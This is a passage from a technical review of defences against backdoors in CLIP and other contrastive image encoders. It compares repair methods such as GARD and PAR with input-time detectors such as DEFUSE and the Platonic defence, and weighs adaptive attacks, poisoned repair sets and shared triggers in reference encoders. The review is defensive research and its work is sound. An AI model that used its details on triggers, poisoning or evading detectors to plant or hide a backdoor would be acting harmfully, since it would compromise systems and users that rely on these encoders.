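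EftCLIP, the method in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025), uses an image segmentation model to look for each object that CLIP detects in a picture. If CLIP detects an umbrella and the segmentation model can't find it, the picture may contain a trigger for "umbrella". EftCLIP then fine-tunes CLIP on clean image-text pairs, with more examples of the affected labels.

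A defender can use EftCLIP without knowing the target, but needs pictures that contain the trigger. Hossain and colleagues added the trigger to 500 or 1,000 images and detected 87% to 90% of them. They don't report a false positive rate, which matters because the two models could also differ on clean pictures.

EftCLIP used 100,000 clean pairs to repair models trained on Conceptual Captions and 250,000 to repair OpenAI's CLIP. On OpenAI's CLIP, the attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 13.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 58.2%. CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate to 17.0% and clean accuracy to 57.0%. The gain in security over ordinary fine-tuning is therefore small, although EftCLIP preserves accuracy better. The paper tested EftCLIP against four attacks, but not against BadCLIP.

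### Repair without a target

GARD, the defence by Wang and colleagues, searches for weaknesses without identifying a target or reconstructing a trigger. For each clean image $x$, it makes two altered versions. In the global version $x^g$, every pixel may change slightly; in the local version $x^p$, an optimised patch covers a square in the middle. GARD chooses both changes to move the image's embedding as far as possible. It then trains the encoder $f$ to bring the embeddings back:

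$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.8\Big[1-\cos\big(f(x^g),f(x)\big)\Big] + 0.8\Big[1-\cos\big(f(x^p),f(x)\big)\Big]$$

The formula shows the loss for one image. Training treats the clean embedding $f(x)$ as fixed, so the altered image's embedding has to move towards it. After each update, GARD searches again for the most damaging changes.

GARD needs both the local patch and the global perturbation. Without the local patch, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time, and without the global perturbation, the BadVision attack succeeded 36.6% of the time. With both, each attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. The local patch doesn't need to match the trigger's position or size, since it worked against BadCLIP, whose trigger was a smaller patch in the corner.

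Wang and colleagues tested GARD against six attacks on two image encoders. It reduced the attack success rate on ImageNet to below 1% in all 12 combinations, using 20,000 labelled ImageNet images and 42.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Clean accuracy fell by up to 2.5 percentage points on the vision transformer and up to 6.2 on the ResNet-50.

Those figures probably understate the loss of accuracy on other tasks, because GARD trained on ImageNet images with captions made from their class names and then measured accuracy on ImageNet. Training on these captions without any repair raised accuracy by about two points. In a caption-retrieval test, where the vision transformer trained on 20,000 ordinary image-caption pairs, clean accuracy fell by two to eight points. ASR in this test reached 1.9% for BadCLIP and 2.6% for the wave pattern.

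The table compares three defences against BadCLIP on a ResNet-50. Each paper used its own backdoored models, so small differences in the results mean little.

| Defence | Tested by | Clean data | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Singh and colleagues | 250,000 pairs | 58.6%, 53.4% | 30.4% |
| PAR | Sun and colleagues | 500,000 pairs | 58.3%, 51.0% | 17.8% |
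| PAR | Wang and colleagues | 500,000 pairs | 58.4%, 50.5% | 2.5% |
| InverTune | Sun and colleagues | 50,000 images | 58.3%, 55.3% | 0.5% |
| InverTune | Wang and colleagues | 50,000 images | 58.4%, 54.7% | 6.1% |
| GARD | Wang and colleagues | 20,000 labelled images | 58.4%, 54.9% | 0.03% |

PAR removed more of the backdoor in the tests where it reduced accuracy more, so its ASR is hard to interpret without the accuracy. PAR also depends heavily on its data. When Wang and colleagues gave it the same 20,000 ImageNet images as GARD, BadCLIP still succeeded 99.9% of the time on the vision transformer.

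### Attackers who prepare for the repair

Singh and colleagues tested PAR against one adaptive attack. They planted a backdoor, removed it with PAR, poisoned the repaired model again, and ran PAR a second time. If PAR only moves a model away from its latest poisoned state, the second repair might return it to the earlier one, where the original backdoor still worked. That didn't happen, at least with the striped overlay they used, but their attacker never trained the backdoor to survive PAR.

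Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of GARD. One attack repeatedly ran two GARD updates on a copy of the model and trained the backdoor to survive them. The other made the model less sensitive to GARD's perturbations, so that it would have less to correct. They combined both methods with BadCLIP and BadVision on the vision transformer, and GARD still reduced the ASR below 1% each time.

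These are the strongest adaptive tests among the repair methods for CLIP, but the first attacker simulated only two training updates. GARD makes about 3,100, training for ten epochs on 20,000 images in batches of 64. A backdoor that survives two updates may not survive thousands, and an attacker with more computing time could simulate more. The main tests of InverTune and EftCLIP used only attacks that were not designed against them.

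These papers also don't show how well their defenses work against BadCLIP++. PAR, InverTune and EftCLIP came out before that attack, and it isn't among the six attacks that Wang and colleagues used to test GARD. All six add a patch or pattern to the image, so GARD also remains untested against triggers that are ordinary objects or concepts already in the scene.

### When the clean data isn't clean

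PAR, InverTune and GARD all need clean data, and GARD tolerates very little contamination. Wang and colleagues added a few BadCLIP images, labelled as the target class, to the 20,000 images they used for the repair.

| Poisoned images added | ASR after GARD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 61.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 68.7% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 60.6% |

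Clean accuracy hardly changes, so the defender can't use it to tell that the repair has failed. A sample of 20,000 pairs from a web dataset with 0.01% poison would contain two poisoned pairs on average. The defender therefore has to vet the repair set carefully or get it from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

Using fewer images would make vetting easier but weaken the repair. With 1,000 images, GARD left BadCLIP's ASR at 14.6% and BadVision's at 87.6%. The images don't have to include the target class, though. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20 pictures of the target class, mushroom, from the set, GARD still reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 0.03%.

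## Detecting triggered inputs when the encoder is in use

A defender who can't repair an encoder, such as the user of an embedding service, can still check each input before acting on the result, because a backdoor does no harm until a triggered input arrives. Older detectors look for predictions that are unusually hard to change. Newer ones test whether the embedding describes the picture it came from.

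### Predictions that resist disturbance

STRIP, a 2019 defence for supervised classifiers, lays other pictures over the input and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes. A truck blended with a cat or a boat should be hard to classify. If the truck carries a trigger for "dog" that dominates the model's response, the blends should still come out as "dog" with high confidence. For $N$ blended copies, let $p_{n,c}$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ on copy $n$. STRIP computes the average entropy

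$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

and flags the input if $H$ is low. The entropy is zero when the classifier is certain about every copy, and about 3.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes.

Li and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10, using SimCLR to train the contrastive encoders. The table shows the share of triggered images STRIP detected at three false positive rates.

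| Training and trigger | 0.5% false positives | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, functional | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Contrastive, patch | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Supervised, patch, true labels | 0.6% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| Supervised, patch, false labels | 0.6% | 30.6% | 59.8% |

On the contrastive encoders, STRIP did no better than flagging images at random. Li and colleagues suggest entanglement as the reason: if triggered images and real dogs have similar embeddings, disturbing them has similar effects. But STRIP also did badly on the supervised model when the poisoned images kept their true labels, so most of the difference in the table comes from the false labels. A false label forces the model to follow the trigger over everything else in the picture. Training with true labels, or contrastively on target-class images, doesn't force this, so the trigger may stop working when another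 picture is laid over it.

The test may also differ from real use, because Li and colleagues describe applying the threshold to training inputs. If they scored poisoned training images, which already show the target class, the figures are weak evidence of how well the method detects a panda image with the trigger added at test time.

BDetCLIP, a 2024 detector for CLIP, changes the text instead of the image. A language model writes accurate descriptions of each class, such as a sentence about a dog's fur and muzzle, and others that join the class name to random words. Switching between the accurate and random descriptions changes a clean image's similarity to the text a lot. It changes a triggered image's similarity less, because that image's embedding depends more on the trigger than on the features in an accurate description. BDetCLIP therefore flags images with a small difference in similarity.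 It needs a text encoder and a list of classes, so it can't be used with image-only encoders.

### Rebuilding the picture from its embedding

DeDe (2025) hides part of an image, then gives a decoder the visible patches and the suspect encoder's embedding of the image. The decoder tries to reconstruct the image, and DeDe measures the pixel-by-pixel error. If a trigger has moved a panda image's embedding close to those of dog images, the embedding should mislead the decoder and the error should be large.

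Chen and colleagues, who built the rival detector DEFUSE, argue that DeDe's decoder can fill the gaps from the visible patches and largely ignore the embedding. They tested triggers of different sizes on traffic-sign images 32 pixels wide. With a trigger of size 4, which hides very little of the sign, the restored images looked much like the originals. DeDe's AUC dropped to 82.4%, while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

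DEFUSE therefore regenerates the whole picture from the embedding alone. It uses Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt. A small added layer $W$ converts the embedding $z = f(x)$ into four tokens that take the place of the prompt. The defender then fine-tunes the parts of the model that read the prompt, using ordinary pictures and their embeddings from the suspect encoder, to minimise

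$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x(t),\,t,\,zW)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x(t)$ is the picture after $t$ steps of added noise, $\epsilon$ is that noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of it.

An embedding keeps the subject of a picture but loses most of the layout, so a clean panda comes back as a different panda in a different pose. Pixel error would be large even though nothing is wrong. DEFUSE instead compares meanings with a separate reference encoder $\phi$, usually DINOv2, a public image-only model. If $\hat x$ is the regenerated picture, the score is

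$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(\hat x)\big)$$

and DEFUSE flags the input if $s(x)$ falls below a threshold. A triggered panda whose target is "banana" should come back as a banana, which DINOv2 places far from the panda. The change of measure makes a large difference. On a basic CLIP backdoor, pixel distance gave an AUC of 73.5% and DINOv2 similarity gave 99.7%. On CTRL, the figures were 60.5% and 90.2%.

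Chen and colleagues justify the method with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{backdoored}\mid x,z) \propto P(x\mid \text{backdoored},z)\,P(\text{backdoored}\mid z)$$

They treat the last factor as constant, which discards anything the embedding's position reveals by itself, the information that density-based filters depend on. They also have no triggered examples from which to estimate the other factor, so they use a poor fit to a model of clean pictures as a sign of a backdoor, but clean pictures can fit poorly too. In 150,000 web images, the lowest scores tended to go to crowded scenes, pictures with several objects, and pictures containing text, so these are the most likely false alarms.

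### Seven attacks and a low base rate

Chen and colleagues compared detectors on CLIP models and on ResNet-18 encoders trained with SimSiam. They report AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between detection rate and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are triggered). Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of test inputs that are triggered. The weakest detectors score close to 0.5, so about half the test images were probably triggered. The table's density detector is the one Huang and colleagues built for CLIP's training data.

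| Attack | Attack success rate | Density detector | DeDe | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 51.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 63.6% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 87.2% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Basic CLIP backdoor | 95.2% | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 84.1% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 99.8% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The density detector matches DEFUSE on the attack it was designed for and nearly matches it on DRUPE, but it performs close to chance on SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and BLTO. DeDe's results are poor partly because the images were 224 pixels wide, whereas the DeDe paper used images 64 pixels wide. According to Chen and colleagues, larger images are harder to restore, which makes pixel error unreliable. This is a fair criticism of DeDe for practical use, though it comes from a competitor. DECREE, also included in the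 comparison, reached 0.95 on the basic CLIP backdoor but 0.48 on BadEncoder. It is designed to judge a whole encoder, so these results don't contradict its success at that task.

An AUPRC of 0.96 can overstate how useful a detector would be in a real application, where few inputs will be triggered. If half the test images were triggered, DEFUSE's published precision and detection rates imply that it flagged about 8% of clean images in the test of the basic CLIP backdoor and about 23% in the CTRL test. If an application received 10,000 pictures, 10 of them with the CLIP trigger, DEFUSE would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 820 clean pictures. Refusing every flagged input would be reasonable only if the operator could accept losing about one clean picture in twelve.

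Chen and colleagues tested a lower base rate in a related task, filtering data in which 1% of the images were poisoned. Each method could discard at most 10% of the data. DEFUSE caught 92.6% of the poison from the basic CLIP backdoor and 73.4% from BadCLIP, but only 43.8% from SSL-Backdoor and 39.4% from BadEncoder. After filtering, SSL-Backdoor's attack success rate was 49.1%, barely below the original 51.2%.

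Adding PatchSearch's classifier step raised DEFUSE's detection rate to at least 99.8% for all four attacks. That classifier must be trained on a set of suspicious images, which a data curator has from the start but an operator would have to build by collecting triggered inputs as they came in.

DEFUSE also worked on other kinds of images when its generator was fine-tuned only on ImageNet photographs. Its AUC was 90% on chest X-rays, 98% on skin lesions, and 95% and 96% on two sets of aerial images. On the X-rays, it caught 87% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 17% of clean ones.

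### An attacker who knows the test

DEFUSE's main adaptive test gives the attacker full access to the encoder, the generator and the reference. The attacker adds a faint perturbation to the input to make the regenerated picture resemble the input more closely. On 50 randomly selected images, the attack reduced the AUC to 78%. When the defender added random noise to the perturbed images, the AUC rose to 90%.

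The drop may overstate the danger. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the perturbed images still activated the backdoor, and the attacker's objective did not require them to. A perturbation could make the regenerated picture match a panda by moving the image's embedding back among those of pandas, which would also stop the trigger from working. The recovery to 90% may also be too optimistic, because this attacker did not prepare for the noise and could have searched for a perturbation that still works when noise is added.

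An attacker might not need a perturbation if the target class resembles the input. The targets in these tests were "banana" and "lorikeet", a kind of parrot, and few pictures look like either. If a trigger makes the encoder treat one breed of dog as another, the regenerated picture will still show a dog, and DINOv2 may rate it as similar enough to the input to pass. Semantic comparison is least sensitive to errors between similar classes, and those could be the errors that matter in a medical application.

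Poisoning the generator's training data seems less promising for the attacker. Chen and colleagues added up to 30,000 malicious images to it, about 3.3% of the total, and detection hardly changed. They suggest that the generator's earlier training keeps it from learning to reproduce backdoored images from their misleading embeddings.

Those percentages imply a training set of about 900,000 pictures, each of which needs an embedding from the suspect encoder. That would be expensive for a user who pays an embedding service per query. Checking an input then takes another run of a large image generator, for which 20 steps are enough.

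DEFUSE can also try to clean a triggered input instead of rejecting it. It adds noise to the image, removes the noise with the generator, and passes the result to the encoder. For the basic CLIP backdoor, this lowered the attack success rate from 95.2% to 8.0%, but accuracy on the triggered images rose only from zero to 22.0%. For BadCLIP, the attack success rate fell from 88.9% to zero and accuracy rose to 28.4%. Both models classify about 60% of clean images correctly, so cleaning prevents the attacker's chosen label much more often than it restores the correct one.

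### Asking whether other encoders agree

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings directly, without generating pictures. It is based on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large encoders come to represent the world in similar ways even when different people train them on different data. Two such encoders give the same picture of a panda different vectors, but both place it near other pandas. If a suspect encoder places a picture among the dogs and trusted encoders place it among the pandas, the disagreement is evidence of tampering.

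Embeddings from different encoders can have different lengths and axes, so the defender can't simply take the cosine between them. The Platonic defence trains a network to translate them into a common space. Let $h$ be the translated embedding from the suspect encoder and $h_1,\dots,h_K$ those from $K$ trusted references. The method assigns the set an energy $E$, a number that is low when the embeddings fit together:

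$$-E = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h,h_k) + \beta$$

Training sets the scale $\alpha > 0$ and the offset $\beta$ along with the network. For each clean picture, the network sees one matched set, in which all the embeddings come from that picture, and $M$ mismatched sets, in which some come from other pictures. With $\mathrm{sig}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, it minimises

$$-\log \mathrm{sig}(-E_{\text{matched}}) - \sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\big(1-\mathrm{sig}(-E_m)\big)$$

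This is the loss for a classifier that separates matched sets from mismatched ones. The defender needs no labels, triggered examples or access to the suspect encoder's weights. When the encoder is in use, the defender treats inputs with high energy as suspicious.

The main tests used two references, DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP. The average AUC was 94% over seven attacks on DINO, an image-only encoder trained without negative pairs, and 95% over two attacks on CLIP. Chen and colleagues planted the backdoors by training finished encoders further, and the seven attacks on DINO succeeded 99% of the time on average. A weaker backdoor, such as one planted by poisoning a small share of the data in a full training run, would move some embeddings less and might be harder to detect.

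### What the guarantee covers

The Platonic defence comes with a theorem about the energy. Let $Z^s$ be the suspect encoder's embedding of a random picture and $Z^r$ the references' embeddings of the same picture. For an ideal energy $E^\star$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^\star] \;\geq\; I(Z^s;Z^r)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The more the encoders have in common, the further apart the two averages are. A second result turns the gap $\gamma$ of a trained energy into a bound on detection. If the energies vary around their averages no more widely than a bell curve with standard deviation $\kappa$, then

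$$\mathrm{AUC} \geq 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

A gap of $8\kappa$ guarantees an AUC above 99.9%, while a gap of $2\kappa$ gives a lower bound of −0.21, which is useless because AUC can't be negative. According to the paper, any energy confined to an interval meets the condition, with $\kappa$ equal to half the interval's length. But the gap can't be longer than the interval, so in that case it never exceeds $2\kappa$ and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem is useful only if the energies cluster much more tightly than the interval alone implies, and a defender has to measure whether they do.

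The larger assumption Chen and colleagues make is that the theorem's mismatched sets can stand for triggered inputs. A mismatched set combines the suspect encoder's embedding of one random picture with the references' embeddings of another, unrelated picture. A triggered panda does resemble one, since the suspect encoder embeds it as a dog and the references embed it as a panda.

But an attacker doesn't choose at random. If the target is "dog" and the triggered picture shows a wolf, their embeddings differ less than those of two unrelated pictures. An attacker who controls training could also move triggered embeddings just far enough to cause a wrong answer, or into a region that contains no natural pictures, where the network has never learned what energy to assign. The proof covers none of these cases, so the evidence that real backdoors can be detected comes from the experiments.

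### Replacing a poisoned embedding

A second version of the Platonic defence corrects the embedding. Its network is trained to recover a clean embedding from a noisy copy, using the references' embeddings of the same picture. At inference, the network moves the suspect embedding over 20 steps towards one that fits the references. Across the seven attacks on DINO, this raised average accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5% and cut the attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4%. Clean accuracy was 77.5%. For the two CLIP attacks, accuracy on triggered images reached 54.8% and the attacks never succeeded. Noisy Alignment was the hardest attack to correct and still succeeded 18.2% of the time.

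These results are far better than DEFUSE's, probably because of the references. Chen and colleagues also tried using DeDe's decoder to correct embeddings, adjusting each one until the restored picture matched the input. On a BadEncoder model this could lower the attack success rate to 22.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 47.4% and accuracy on triggered images never rose above 0.2%. Restoration error can be used to detect a wrong embedding without showing where it should be, which is the information a trusted encoder supplies.

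It is less clear how much of the corrected embedding still comes from the suspect encoder. To test a stronger attacker, Chen and colleagues used four references and corrupted some of them.

| Corrupted references | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 59.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.7% | 32.4% | 25.7% |
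| AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 52.6% | 52.7% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| All four | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The two accuracy columns are almost identical in every row, so it hardly mattered whether the suspect encoder's embedding was clean or poisoned. The references seem to have determined the answer almost entirely. In the main tests, which used two references, accuracy was about ten points lower on triggered images than on clean ones, so the suspect encoder had some influence there. Accuracy fell most when the corrupted pair was DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, the method's default references.

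### Who vouches for the reference

Both methods require the defender to trust a reference encoder instead of the suspect one. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 were also trained on images collected in bulk from the web, where an attacker who buys expired domains can put images into several training sets at once. If the suspect encoder and the reference had learned the same trigger and target, DEFUSE would regenerate a dog from the triggered panda, the reference would also place the panda among the dogs, and the input would pass. The Platonic defence looks for disagreement between the encoders, so it would miss the input too.

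Neither paper trains a reference on the suspect encoder's poisoned data, but shared backdoors are plausible. The birthday-cake pattern that Huang and colleagues recovered worked on their own CLIP model and on a public one from another project.

A reference encoder that learns differently from the suspect one should offer some protection. An image-only encoder isn't trained on the captions that tie a CLIP trigger to its target, and in tests without captions by Saha and colleagues, a trigger scattered over random images had little effect. DINOv2 is therefore probably a safer reference for a suspect CLIP model than SigLIP 2, which also learned from captions. Using a different type of encoder doesn't give the same protection against image-only poison, because an image-text model may also learn that the trigger and the target class appear together.

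A defender who has a trustworthy encoder can simply use it instead of the suspect one. In the main image-only tests of the Platonic defence, the suspect was DINO and one of the references was its successor, DINOv2. Replacing DINO with DINOv2 would have removed the backdoor and avoided the need to run three encoders and a translation network for every input.

A company may keep a suspect encoder because it has millions of stored embeddings that only work with that model, or a downstream classifier that would be expensive to rebuild and retest. DINOv2 can't directly replace CLIP for matching pictures to descriptions because it has no text encoder of its own. A specialised encoder may also represent distinctions, in tissue samples for example, that no general-purpose model does. Comparing it with general-purpose reference encoders can't confirm those distinctions. The Platonic defence's guaranteed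 gap in energy is the information that the encoders share, so the guarantee is weakest for specialised encoders, which are the hardest to replace.
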